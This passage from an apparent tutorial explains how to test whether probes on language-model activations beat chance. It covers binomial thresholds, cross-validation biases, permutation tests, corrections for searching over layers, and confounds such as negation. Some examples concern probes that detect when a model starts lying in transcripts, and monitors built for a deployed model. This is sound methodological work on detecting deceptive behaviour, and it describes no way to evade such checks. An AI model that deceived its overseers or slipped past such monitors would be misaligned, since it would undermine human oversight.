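The chance-level accuracy *p* is 0.5 for two balanced classes and should be the majority-class share for unequal ones. To beat chance in a one-sided test at the 5% level, a probe must get at least *k* answers right, where *k* is the smallest score that guessing would reach at most 5% of the time. With 20 statements split evenly between two classes, guessing gets 14 or more right 5.8% of the time and 15 or more right 2.1% of the time, so the probe must get at least 15 right.

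| Test examples | Smallest significant score | Accuracy | Probability under guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 0.021 |
| 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.040 |
| 100 | 59 | 59% | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 527 | 52.7% | 0.047 |

Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, made this problem widely known among neuroscientists. They ran three common classifiers on 100 sets of random numbers with arbitrary labels. With fewer than 100 examples, some two-class scores reached 70%. Changing the number of folds or repeating the cross-validation up to 20 times made almost no difference, and leaving out one example at a time made the scores vary more. Brain activity recorded before each event, when there was nothing yet to decode, gave similar results.

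Combrisson and Jerbi also published a table of thresholds that a score has to exceed: 70% for 20 examples, 62.5% for 40 and 58% for 100. Similarly, *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* requires more than 56% from a participant with 200 trials. Combrisson and Jerbi's statement that the 50% chance level holds only for infinite samples is confusing, because the expected score is 50% at any sample size. A larger sample only narrows the spread around it.

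In *Machine Learning*, a column for *Discover* magazine, Neuroskeptic presented the paper as correcting an error that was leading many neuroscientists astray. Some practitioners objected that it attacked a straw man, since everyone in the field already knew that a score of 60% needs a statistical test. Combrisson and Jerbi had acknowledged that the problem was well known in machine learning, but they cited fifteen brain-decoding studies that, by their account, had no test allowing for sample size. If they read those studies correctly, the warning was needed. The critics had a stronger objection to the table, which assumes independent examples and therefore suits few real brain datasets.

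### Why cross-validated scores need a different test

Cross-validation breaks the assumption that the probes' answers are independent, even when the examples are. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples, so a chance pattern in the sample that misleads one probe will probably mislead the others too.

In *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014) measured the effect on random data with 30, 50 or 100 examples. For each scheme, they generated 10,000 datasets and counted how many gave a significant result in the binomial test at the 5% level. A valid test should give a significant result for about 5% of them.

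| Cross-validation scheme | Random datasets declared significant |
|---|---|
| Leave one out | 8–10% |
| Ten folds, repeated ten times | 7% |
| Five folds, repeated ten times | 4–5% |
| Two folds, repeated ten times | 0–1% |

Leave-one-out cross-validation produces too many false positives. Repeated two-fold cross-validation produces too few, partly because averaging over many splits narrows the spread of scores. The false-positive rate also depends on the number of features. With another classifier, 100 examples and leave-one-out cross-validation, it fell from 13% with 40 features to 2% with 10,000. No single correction to the binomial threshold could therefore work for every probe.

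Schreiber and Krekelberg found that whether a result appears significant also depends on what the researcher counts as a coin toss. In their simulations of pure noise, split by block, counting each of the 15 test sets as one toss gave no false positives in 1,000 experiments. When they tested each block ten times with different partners and counted 150 tosses, 16% of the experiments appeared significant. A *t*-test on the test sets' scores also gave too many false positives, even without repeats. Error bars across folds are misleading for the same reason, so Schreiber and Krekelberg suggest marking the 95th percentile of the null distribution on the graph instead.

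The choice of test can affect a diagnosis. Noirhomme and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 16 patients with severe brain damage tried to answer questions through a brain–computer interface. Success would suggest that a patient could understand and follow a command. Three patients passed the binomial test, but only one passed a permutation test, which repeats the whole cross-validation on shuffled labels. The binomial test can also miss a result, as in their Parkinson's disease data, where a score of 62% was significant by permutation but below the binomial threshold of 66%.

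### Scores below chance

Cross-validation on small samples can also produce scores far below chance. Suppose a probe is tested with leave-one-out cross-validation on 20 statements, half of them true. When the test statement is true, the training set has nine true and ten false statements. A probe that finds nothing useful in the activations then predicts the more common label, "false". The reverse happens when the test statement is false, so the probe gets all 20 wrong.

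*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows that the method can lower AUROC too. Holding out a positive example leaves one fewer positive in the training set, which tends to lower the held-out example's score. On random data, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23 instead of 0.5. The remedy is to also remove one random training example of the opposite class, so that every training set has the same class balance. On 49 real datasets, this raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81. The bias also favours weaker penalties on the weights, so it can distort the choice of α.

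The same problem occurs in regression. If the prediction for each left-out example is the mean of the remaining labels, leaving out a high value lowers the prediction, so the correlation between predictions and labels is exactly −1. With 20 examples, *R*² is −0.11.

Larger folds reduce the bias but don't remove it unless their classes are exactly balanced. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, found AUROCs below 0.3 on random data when they pooled predictions from ten folds before calculating the score. They recommend calculating AUROC within each fold and averaging the results. This is useful for probes with data grouped by document, because whole documents seldom divide into perfectly balanced folds.

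Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, identified a cause of below-chance accuracy that operates even when the classes are the same size. If the test examples of a class lie slightly above the class average, the remaining training examples must lie slightly below it. When the two classes barely differ, this can reverse their order between training and test. Etzel (2016), in a blog post of the same title, illustrates this with two classes of 12 numbers, drawn from distributions with means 0.1 and −0.1. In one fold, the order of the classes happened to be reversed in the held-out numbers, and a classifier trained on the rest got one of eight right.

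Jamalabadi and colleagues report that the scores in such samples have a lopsided distribution, with the most common score above chance and a long tail below it. Etzel accepts their explanation of the low scores but suspects that their way of shuffling labels contributed to the odd shapes. Etzel advises treating a score below chance as poor performance to investigate, not as a sign that the classifier has learned the distinction in reverse. Such scores may also come from paired rows on opposite sides of a split, described earlier, or from a counterbalanced design, which a later section explains.

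### When the binomial test is enough

All these difficulties come from reusing the same examples for training and testing. Noirhomme and colleagues consider the binomial test valid with an independent test set. For a probe, this means choosing the layer and penalty on the training data, fitting one probe and applying it once to new items. Hebart gives the same rule in *Statistics for MVPA*, a lecture on decoding brain data. Researchers who study language models can often follow this rule because they can write or collect thousands of statements, while a patient may tire after ten trials.

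The test items must also be independent of one another. In the earlier example, a test set of 320 statements covered only 40 cities. If the probe's 320 answers were independent, it would need an accuracy of 55% for the result to be significant. But if it tended to get all the statements about a city right or all of them wrong, the set would provide little more information than 40 independent answers, for which the threshold is 65%.

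With a large test set, significance is easy to reach and is a poor measure of how well the probe works. On 10,000 balanced statements, an accuracy of 50.8% is significant, though a monitor with that accuracy would be useless. A confidence interval is more informative. For an accuracy of 60%, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70% on 100 statements and from 57% to 63% on 1,000.

When the test set is small, a probe's score can be too uncertain to show whether it beats chance. *Intention Collapse* (2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 1.00 on its training data and 0.57 on its test data, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.79, which includes the chance level of 0.5. It gives no interval for another probe because there were so few positive examples that some of the random resamples used to calculate the interval contained none.

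A result that misses significance is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. A probe with a true accuracy of 65% would reach the required 15 out of 20 only about a quarter of the time. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues add in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* (2021) that accuracy can be worse at detecting a difference between two groups than a test designed for that purpose. Accuracy counts a narrow miss the same as a large one, so it discards information about how far apart the groups are.

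## Running a permutation test

A permutation test doesn't assume any particular distribution for cross-validated scores. The researcher shuffles the labels to break their link with the activations, reruns the same analysis, and repeats both steps many times. The resulting scores form the null distribution, the spread of scores the analysis produces when the labels are unrelated to the activations. If few or none of these scores reach the score from the real labels, chance is a poor explanation for that score.

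### The procedure and its p-value

Hebart sets out the procedure for brain decoding. For a probe, it looks like this:

1. Fix the folds, the candidate layers and penalties, and the measure of success before looking at any results.
2. Run the whole analysis with the real labels and record the score *s*.
3. Shuffle the labels across the dataset, leaving the activations where they are.
4. Run the whole analysis again with the shuffled labels, training every probe afresh, and record the score.
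5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are *B* shuffled scores, *s*₁ to *s*<sub>B</sub>.
6. Count the shuffled scores that equal or exceed *s*, and calculate the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : s_b \ge s\}}{B + 1}$$

If 7 of 1,000 shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, *p* is (7 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.008. The added ones count the real labels as one of the possible arrangements. When the null hypothesis is true, the real labels are no different from the shuffled ones, so the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 scores. Without the added ones, *p* would be zero if the real labels outscored every shuffle, which no finite number of random shuffles can justify. With a small dataset, the researcher can try every possible arrangement instead, and *p* is then the share of arrangements, including the real one, that score at least as high as *s*.

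The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can get.

| Shuffles (*B*) | Smallest possible *p* | Shuffled scores that may reach *s* with *p* still at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.0050 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 49 |

The p-value is also an estimate. If the exact value is 0.05, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.015 with 200 shuffles and 0.007 with 1,000. Borderline results therefore need at least 1,000 shuffles.

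*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) used 200 shuffles to test probes on five sets of text representations. Each probe beat every shuffle, so all five got a p-value of 0.00498, the smallest possible with 200 shuffles. Because the p-values are identical, finding the best probe requires comparing the scores.

Training a probe a thousand times sounds expensive, but there is a shortcut for ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights. Its predictions for a test fold are

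$$\hat{y}_{\text{test}} = X_{\text{test}}\,(X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where *X* holds the training activations, one row per example, and *y* the training labels. Everything to the left of *y* is the same for every shuffle, so the researcher calculates it once per fold and then multiplies it by each new set of labels. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, estimates that 1,000 shuffles of 2,000 examples in 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. Logistic regression has no such shortcut, because its predictions are not a linear function of the labels. A researcher could switch to ridge regression for this reason, but should check that the two kinds of probe rank the layers in the same way.

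### Rerunning the whole cross-validation

In step 4, the researcher can shuffle the labels once and keep that order through all the folds, or reshuffle them within each fold. *MVPA permutation schemes* (Etzel and Braver, 2013) calls these methods dataset-wise and fold-wise, and reports that they often produce different null distributions.

In a blog post of the same name, Etzel illustrates this with a person who completes three scanning runs, each with three blocks of one task and three of another. The decoder trains on two runs and is tested on the third. In the dataset-wise scheme, run 1 keeps the same shuffled labels whenever it appears. In the fold-wise scheme, run 1 may have different labels when the decoder is tested on run 2 than when it is tested on run 3. On a simulated dataset where the decoder scored 64%, the p-value was 0.013 with dataset-wise shuffling and 0.001 with fold-wise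 shuffling. On a second dataset, the values were 0.061 and 0.032, so the result was significant at the 5% level only with fold-wise shuffling.

Fold-wise shuffling gives smaller p-values because it removes the dependence between folds that overlapping training sets create in the real analysis. When each fold gets newly shuffled labels, high and low scores tend to cancel out in the average. This makes the null distribution too narrow, so a score that could easily occur by chance looks unusually high.

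Etzel preferred the dataset-wise scheme but did not claim it was best in every case. *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* (Valente and colleagues, 2021) found in simulations that the only valid strategy was to estimate the entire cross-validation error on each shuffled dataset. Hebart also lists fold-wise shuffling as invalid, along with shuffling only the training labels or only the test labels during cross-validation.

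Shuffling only the training labels is valid when the test set is separate, because only one probe is trained per shuffle and there are no overlapping folds whose dependence the shuffling could destroy. Kong and Li (2026) did this in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, which studies whether language models represent how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question. They shuffled the labels of 144 training prompts 1,000 times and tested each new probe on the same 98 prompts with their original labels.

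A permutation test repeats the whole analysis for each shuffle, including every step that used the labels. When Kong and Li chose the penalty by cross-validation before a permutation test, they chose it again for every shuffle. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) shows that repeating such a step can change the strength of the evidence. It arranges 75 social roles in five levels, from small-scale to large-scale, and looks for a direction in a language model's activations that follows this order. The direction comes from a contrast between the small-scale and large-scale roles, so it depends on the labels. With 20,000 shuffles, the evidence for the ordering was strong when the direction stayed fixed and weaker when it was recomputed for each shuffle. The second test is fairer, because a direction chosen to separate two sets of roles will separate them to some extent even if the labels mean nothing.

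Rerunning the whole procedure for each shuffle also keeps the comparison fair, because any quirk of the procedure, such as the tendency of leave-one-out cross-validation to score below chance, affects the shuffled scores as well as the real one.

The cross-validation scheme also affects how easily the test detects a real effect. Valente and colleagues found that repeatedly splitting the data in half was the most sensitive scheme. Its accuracy was slightly lower than that of the others, because halving the data leaves less for training. Choosing the scheme with the highest accuracy may therefore result in a weaker test.

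### Which labels can be swapped

Permutation tests assume that examples are exchangeable, though not that they are independent. Labels are exchangeable if, under the null hypothesis, swapping them leaves the joint distribution of labels and activations unchanged, so that a shuffled dataset looks like one the experiment could have produced if there were no effect. Hebart lists the belief that permutation tests have no assumptions as a common misunderstanding.

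Schreiber and Krekelberg shuffled the labels of individual time points in their simulated recordings of pure noise. Far more than 5% of the noise datasets came out as significant, even though they had split the data correctly, by block.

The cause was again the slow fMRI signal, which makes the decoder tend to get an entire block right or wrong. Its score therefore varies widely between noise datasets. Shuffling single time points mixes the labels within each block, which makes the errors nearly independent, so the shuffled scores cluster too tightly around 50%. When Schreiber and Krekelberg shuffled whole blocks of labels instead, the false-positive rate was the intended 5%.

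Recordings from one scanning run share features such as the position of the head, so Hebart advises against moving labels between runs. Within a run, labels can be shuffled freely only if successive recordings are independent. If they are not, the only valid permutation is to swap the two labels throughout the run.

This leaves few arrangements. With five runs, there are 2⁵, or 32, ways to choose which runs have their labels exchanged. Exchanging the labels in every run just renames the classes and gives the same accuracy, so only 16 arrangements are distinct. The smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, so no score can be significant at the 5% level. Eight runs give 128 arrangements and a minimum of 0.008. This is one reason to prefer many short runs to a few long ones, as Valente and colleagues also recommend.

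For language models, the counterpart of a block is often a document. If a probe predicts from single tokens whether a story's narrator is lying, the researcher has to shuffle the labels between stories and give every token its story's new label. With three honest and three lying narrators, there are 20 possible arrangements of the labels. Swapping every label in the real arrangement produces another with the same accuracy, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1, even if the stories contain 10,000 tokens. With four stories of each kind, there are 70 arrangements and the minimum is 0.029.

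In the dataset of 1,600 city statements, every city has four true statements and four false ones. Shuffling the labels of individual statements would give different labels to rewordings of the same claim, which never happens in the real data. A better method is to toss a coin for each city and, on heads, swap "true" and "false" in all eight of its statements. Tossing one coin per country is safer still, because the five cities in a country share that country's name. With 40 countries, there are about a trillion possible arrangements.

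Kong and Li handled a harder case, with four possible labels and training prompts from 18 scenarios. For every shuffle, they drew one relabelling per scenario and applied it to all the prompts in that scenario, so prompts in a scenario that had shared a label still shared one. A relabelling might turn every "favours" into "challenges", for example. The real probes reached a balanced accuracy of about 65% in each of three language models, which exceeded the null distribution. Chance accuracy would have been awkward to calculate with a formula, because the test prompts had only three of the four labels. A probe that ignored the activations would average 33% if it never predicted the missing label and 25% if it predicted all four equally often. The shuffled probes account for this automatically.

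Groups can also be hidden inside a class. The classes "animals" and "tools" might each contain only a few different items, with many pictures of each. BCCN Munich's *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data*, an announcement of a paper by Jamalabadi and colleagues, explains that classifiers exploit such subclasses and score too high even when both classes come from the same distribution. The inflation depends on the number of subclasses and on how similar the examples within each one are. Jamalabadi and colleagues recommend shuffling the labels of whole subclasses, which restored the intended false-positive rate. In a probing dataset, the subclasses might be sentence templates or the names that fill them.

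### Slow drift in recordings and text

Neuroscientists have had more trouble with signals that drift slowly over a whole session than with blocks or documents, which have clear boundaries. Any two drifting signals tend to be correlated, even if they are unrelated. In a satirical 2021 study by the neuroscientist Guido Meijer, 70% of neurons in the mouse brain were correlated with cryptocurrency prices. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a more realistic case. A mouse does a task in which images appear mostly on the left for about 100 trials, then mostly on the right. If the electrode drifts away from a neuron after the first 100 trials, the neuron seems to fire only during the "left" period, and a standard test finds a strong association.

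Errors of this kind may have affected a major finding about decision-making. Many studies had reported neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, that encode action values, the reward an animal expects from each available action. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of any task. They paired these neurons with simulated sessions of a learning task and applied the standard regression.

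The analysis classified 42% of neurons that did not encode an action value as encoding the value of exactly one action. If trials had been independent, the figure would have been just under 10%, since there are two actions and each is tested at the 5% level. The analysis also identified 42% of simulated neurons that did encode an action value, so this measure could not distinguish the two kinds of neuron. The significance threshold assumed independent trials, but expected rewards and firing rates both change slowly as the animal learns, so the regression coefficient varies much more by chance than the test allows.

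Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein could not detect any action-value neurons when they reanalysed real recordings with a method that allows for drift. A 2021 reply, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, disputes their conclusion but agrees that slow fluctuations in both signals make a genuine correlation hard to demonstrate.

Shuffling individual trials does not solve the problem, because it destroys the drift in the labels. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared several alternatives on simulated drifting signals and got the best results from the pseudosession method, which works when the experimenter generated the labels at random. The researcher reruns the random procedure that produced the original sequence of left and right periods, then calculates the score for the new sequence, which has periods of similar length. If the neurons are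 unrelated to the task, the real sequence should score no better than the new ones. For behaviour that nobody randomised, The Transmitter recommends the session permutation test, which pairs the neural activity from one session with the behaviour from another.

Hidden states also change gradually along a text, because they carry information about a token's position and about the topic, which usually lasts for many sentences. Labels often come in long stretches too. Suppose a researcher has transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, in which a model begins by answering honestly and starts lying at a random point. A probe that only learned to answer "lying" in the second half of a transcript would be right about 75% of the time. If the researcher shuffled the labels of individual tokens, the null scores would be close to 50%, and the probe's score would appear highly significant. Splitting the data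 by transcript would not expose the problem, because the same rule would work about as well on held-out transcripts.

The pseudosession method exposes a probe's reliance on position. The researcher draws new starting points for the lies, relabels the tokens accordingly and trains new probes. These probes can also learn to answer "lying" in the second half, so the null scores centre on about 75% and the original probe's score is no longer unusual. If nobody randomised the original starting points, the researcher can instead swap whole label sequences between transcripts of similar length. If lies tend to come late in all the transcripts, they also come late in the swapped sequences, so the null distribution again includes the accuracy a probe can achieve from position alone.

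### Searching over layers

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to work out what the people were feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 voxels. At a threshold of *p* < 0.001, which many researchers considered strict, 16 voxels were significant, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. About eight false positives would be expected at that threshold if the tests were independent. After correction for the number of tests, no voxels were significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

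A probing study searches over fewer places, but the problem is the same. If none of a model's 32 layers carries information about the label, and the researcher tests each layer at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{32} = 0.81$$

for independent tests. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how similar they are.

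The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 32 layers the threshold becomes 0.0016, and a permutation test needs at least 639 shuffles to reach it. Holm's method, which *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) uses for comparisons across 14 models, is slightly more lenient. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, stopping at the first result that is not significant. Both methods guard against the worst case, so they are stricter than necessary when the layers resemble one another.

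A permutation test can take the resemblance into account. For each shuffle, the researcher trains probes on all the layers with the same shuffled labels and keeps only the highest score. The p-value for layer ℓ, whose real score is *s*<sub>ℓ</sub>, is then

$$p_\ell = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \max_k s_{b,k} \ge s_\ell\}}{B+1}$$

where *s*<sub>b,k</sub> is the score of layer *k* in shuffle *b*. If all 32 layers were identical, the highest score would be the same as any single one, and there would be no penalty for the search. The more the layers differ, the higher the best shuffled score tends to be. With this correction, the chance of even one false positive among all the layers is at most 5%.

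The same method works for any search. *Spectrotemporal content of human auditory working memory represented in functional connectivity patterns* shuffled labels within scanning runs 500 times and each time kept the highest group average across all the patterns of brain connections it tested. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* tried ten settings for the number of connections the classifier used, and kept the best of the ten accuracies from each of 10,000 shuffles. This corrects properly for the search, but the paper shuffled the training labels separately in each fold, which, for the reasons given above, makes the null distribution too narrow.

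Searching for the best layer can raise a probe's score above chance even when its training labels are meaningless. Mishra and colleagues trained probes to judge whether an answer to a medical exam question is correct, and as a check they also trained probes on shuffled labels. The shuffled-label probes had an average AUROC of 0.488 across all the layers tested, four models and four writing styles, close to the chance level of 0.5. When only the best layer for each combination of model and style was counted, the AUROC averaged 0.557 and ranged from 0.497 to 0.622.

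Mishra and colleagues' real probes scored between 0.71 and 0.77 on average at their best layers, so the search alone does not explain their result. But they cite 0.488 as confirmation that the probes detect correctness, which compares the best real layer with the average shuffled one. The fair comparison is with the best shuffled layers, and it shrinks the gap by about 0.07. They report no p-value for the check and do not say how many times they shuffled the labels. For a weaker probe, the choice of comparison could change the conclusion. A best-layer AUROC of 0.60 is well above 0.488, but shuffled labels produced higher values in two of the 16 combinations.

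A researcher can also avoid the correction by testing only once. *Excess Separability* specifies in advance the single number it will test, so there is no search to correct for. Choosing the layer on separate data, as described earlier, also makes the correction unnecessary. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowing Before Answering*, using probes that classify whether a set of documents answers a question, fails to answer it or contains conflicting answers. They chose the layer on 10% of their questions and calculated the final accuracy on another 20%.

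### From one network to many

A permutation test on one person's brain data supports a claim about that person. To make a claim about people in general, neuroscientists have usually calculated an accuracy for each participant and used a *t*-test to check whether the average exceeds chance. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, argue that the *t*-test doesn't support that claim.

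The argument depends on a person's true accuracy, which is the average over endless repetitions of the experiment with that person. Bad luck can push a measured accuracy below 50%, but the true accuracy can't be that low because a brain region either carries information about the condition or carries none. The population average can therefore equal 50% only if everyone's true accuracy is 50%, so rejecting the hypothesis that the average is 50% shows only that some people have the effect. Suppose that four people in a group of 20 have a true accuracy of 80% and the rest are at 50%. The average is 56%, which would often be significant in a *t*-test even though 16 of the 20 people don't have the effect.

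Ordinary brain activation doesn't have this problem, because one person's activation can rise in a condition while another's falls, so the average can be zero even when there are real differences between people. In simulations with 17 participants, Allefeld and colleagues found that more variation between people made a *t*-test on activation less likely to reach significance but made a *t*-test on accuracies more likely to, which would suggest that the effect was typical when it was actually less consistent.

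The argument assumes that the cross-validation is free of the biases that push scores below chance. It also doesn't apply when training and test conditions differ, as Allefeld and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a probe trained on plain statements can have a true accuracy far below 50% on negated ones because it reverses the answers.

Allefeld and colleagues propose estimating how common the effect is instead. Let *p* be the p-value of the lowest-scoring participant. If at most a share γ₀ of the population has the effect, the probability that a randomly chosen person scores at least that high is no more than γ₀ + (1 − γ₀)*p*. For *N* participants chosen independently, the probability that all of them do is at most

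$$\left[\gamma_0 + (1-\gamma_0)\,p\right]^N$$

If this is below 0.05, the researcher can conclude that more than a share γ₀ of the population has the effect. With five participants, a *p* of 0.01 for the lowest-scoring participant and γ₀ = 0.5, the result is 0.505⁵, or 0.033, which supports the claim that most people have the effect. With only four participants, the result is 0.065, which is too high to support that claim.

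Even perfect results from a small group support only a modest claim:

| Participants or networks, all with a clear effect | Largest share of the population shown to have it |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |

Hebart accepts the logic but considers it unclear how serious the problem is in practice, and notes that the alternative is less sensitive because a single participant with a weak result can make it miss an effect. A *t*-test is still a reasonable way to find out whether a group's data contain any information at all; the objection is to using its result to call the effect typical.

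For neural networks, the equivalent of a participant depends on the claim. For a claim about one particular model, a permutation test over statements or documents is enough. This is usually the case for a monitor, because its developers build it for the model they plan to deploy. A claim about what a given architecture and training method produce requires several networks trained from different random seeds. Training five probes with different seeds on one network doesn't meet this requirement, because all five read the same activations.

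A claim about language models in general needs a sample of models, and existing models are a poor sample because many are related. The 16 models Huq and colleagues tested include four versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, from different stages of its training. Counting all four as independent would overstate the evidence. Kong and Li found their effect in all three of the models they tested. Even if those three were a random sample, the table shows that this result would establish only that the effect occurs in at least about 37% of models.

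### What a significant result establishes

A permutation test evaluates the hypothesis that the labels and the activations are unrelated. Shuffling the labels also breaks their link with everything else in the data, including sentence length, topic and writing style. The deception probe whose training transcripts contained lies only in role-play would score higher on the real labels than on any shuffled set just by detecting role-play, because the shuffled labels no longer match the role-play prompts. Hebart warns that a permutation test corrects for a confounding variable only if the researcher accounts for that variable when shuffling, for instance by swapping labels only between sentences of equal length.

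A significant result also doesn't show that the network learned anything in training. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* compared how pairs of networks arrange words by similarity, and shuffled only among words of equal length. The real score was higher than every shuffled score in every comparison, including those where one network was an untrained image model with random weights.

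## Ruling out confounding variables

A confounding variable, or confound, is a variable outside the researcher's interest that correlates with the label in the data and that a probe can read from the activations instead of the label. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, use brain size as their example. Men's brains are larger on average than women's, so a decoder that seems to detect sex differences in local anatomy may only be measuring brain size. Whether brain size counts as a confound depends on the question. It is a confound for someone studying local anatomy, but someone who only wants correct predictions can use it.

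Negation can do the same to a truth probe. The quickest way to make a true statement false is to insert "not", so a hastily written dataset of 1,000 statements might look like this:

| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| True | 400 | 100 |
| False | 100 | 400 |

A probe that outputs "false" whenever it detects "not" is right on 800 of the 1,000 statements. It would do equally well on new cities and countries, so holding some out for the test set doesn't reveal the problem.

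### Why a permutation test misses a confound

As with the role-play transcripts, shuffling the labels in the negation dataset breaks their link with the confound as well as with negation. Probes trained on the shuffled labels score about 50%, so the negation detector's 80% looks highly significant even if the detector relies on the confound.

Snoek and colleagues showed this with brain scans of 217 people. They gave their decoder only each person's total brain size, and it predicted sex with an F1 score of about 0.8, where chance was 0.5. (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms.) A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles gave a p-value below 0.001.

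In another case, a permutation test supported a prediction that age alone could explain. In *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from brain scans of about 600 adults aged 18 to 88. The average error was 4.1 points, compared with 6.1 with shuffled labels, and *p* was again below 0.001. But fluid intelligence declines with age, and a model given only each person's age had an average error of 4.0.

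The easiest first check is to train a model on the suspected confound alone, as both groups did. If that model scores nearly as well as the probe, the researcher needs one of the remedies below.

### Balancing by design

It is best to deal with a confound before collecting the data. For each city, the researcher can write a true and a false statement both with and without "not": "Paris is in France", "Paris is in Japan", "Paris is not in Japan" and "Paris is not in France". Half of the negated statements are then true, so a probe cannot predict truth just by detecting "not". To balance length as well, the researcher can pair each correct country with an incorrect one whose name has the same number of tokens.

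Balancing a design works only for variables that the researcher has thought of and can control. For example, researchers don't know a participant's brain size before the scan, or how confident a language model will be before they run it. A design that is balanced over the whole dataset also may not be balanced within each cross-validation fold.

Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018) demonstrate the problem with a small experiment in *The Same Analysis Approach*. A participant completes four scanning runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B comes first in the other two, a standard precaution called counterbalancing. Suppose the conditions have no effect, and the brain signal is 10 on the first trial of each run and 20 on the second.

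| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A, B | A, B | B, A | B, A |
| Signal in A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Signal in B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Both conditions average 15, so a *t*-test correctly finds no difference. If we hold out run 1 and train a decoder on the rest, A averages (10 + 20 + 20)/3, or 16.7, in the training runs, and B averages 13.3. The decoder learns that high values mean A, but in run 1 A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both wrong. It also gets both wrong in every other fold, so its accuracy is 0%.

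Removing a run always leaves the opposite order in the majority, so the decoder learns a rule that is wrong for the held-out run. Adding more runs doesn't fix this. Without noise, the accuracy stays at 0%, and with noise it moves towards 50% but may still differ significantly from it. Görgen and colleagues found significant below-chance accuracy in real scans of 17 people with six runs each.

One remedy is to choose the order at random for each run. The expected accuracy is then 50%, but a four-run experiment never gives 50%. It gives 0% with probability 3/8, 75% with probability 1/2 and 100% with probability 1/8. A better remedy is to choose the folds so that every training set has one run of each order. A and B then have the same training average, and the accuracy is always 50%.

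A text dataset can have the same flaw. If the true statements contain "not" in half of the topics and the false statements contain it in the other half, negation is balanced overall, but leaving out one topic unbalances the training set. An activation that responds only to "not" then behaves like the signal in the table. Writing all four combinations of truth and negation for every city avoids this, as long as each city's four statements stay in the same fold.

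### The same analysis on other inputs

Researchers often check for a confound with a simpler test than the one they use for their main result. In the four-run example, suppose participants respond in 100 milliseconds on first trials and 200 on second trials. A *t*-test on the reaction times shows no difference between A and B, which seems to rule out trial order as a confound, even though it caused the entire result.

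Görgen and colleagues propose running each control through exactly the same analysis as the main data, with the same folds, classifier and measure of success. They do this with three kinds of input: design variables, such as the condition, run number and trial number; control data recorded during the experiment, such as reaction times; and simulated data with no effect in it.

| Input in place of the brain signal | Expected accuracy | Accuracy obtained |
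|---|---|---|
| Condition (A = 1, B = 2) | 100% | 100% |
| Run number | 50% | 50% |
| Trial number within the run | 50% | 0% |
| Reaction time | 50% | 0% |
| Random numbers, many simulations | 50% on average | 50% on average |

The first row shows that the analysis could detect a real effect, and the third row shows the problem. Only the reaction times require a participant, so the researcher can find the problem and test new folds before scanning anyone.

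To check a truth probe for confounds, the researcher replaces each hidden state with the number of tokens in the statement, then with a 1 or 0 for whether it contains "not", then with the template number, and reruns the whole cross-validation each time. A score far from 50% in either direction is a sign of a possible confound, but it doesn't prove that the variable affected the main result. The check also misses any confound that nobody thinks to test.

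Görgen and colleagues' second example involves a confound that is harder to foresee. Participants pressed a button 12 times per run with the left hand and three times with the right, and a linear classifier was trained to distinguish the hands using one averaged brain pattern per hand and run. Its accuracy was significantly above chance all over the brain within two seconds of the press, before blood oxygen could have responded. This happened because an average of three presses is noisier than an average of 12. Even if both classes have the same mean, a boundary just beside the tighter cluster classifies nearly all of that class and almost half of the other correctly. With 12 presses for each hand, the early effect disappeared. The same problem can affect a probe on hidden states averaged over the tokens of a text if one class has shorter texts.

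### Discarding examples afterwards

When the data already exist, the researcher can discard examples until the confound no longer correlates with the label. In the negation dataset, this means keeping 100 statements from each cell of the table and discarding 600 of the 1,000.

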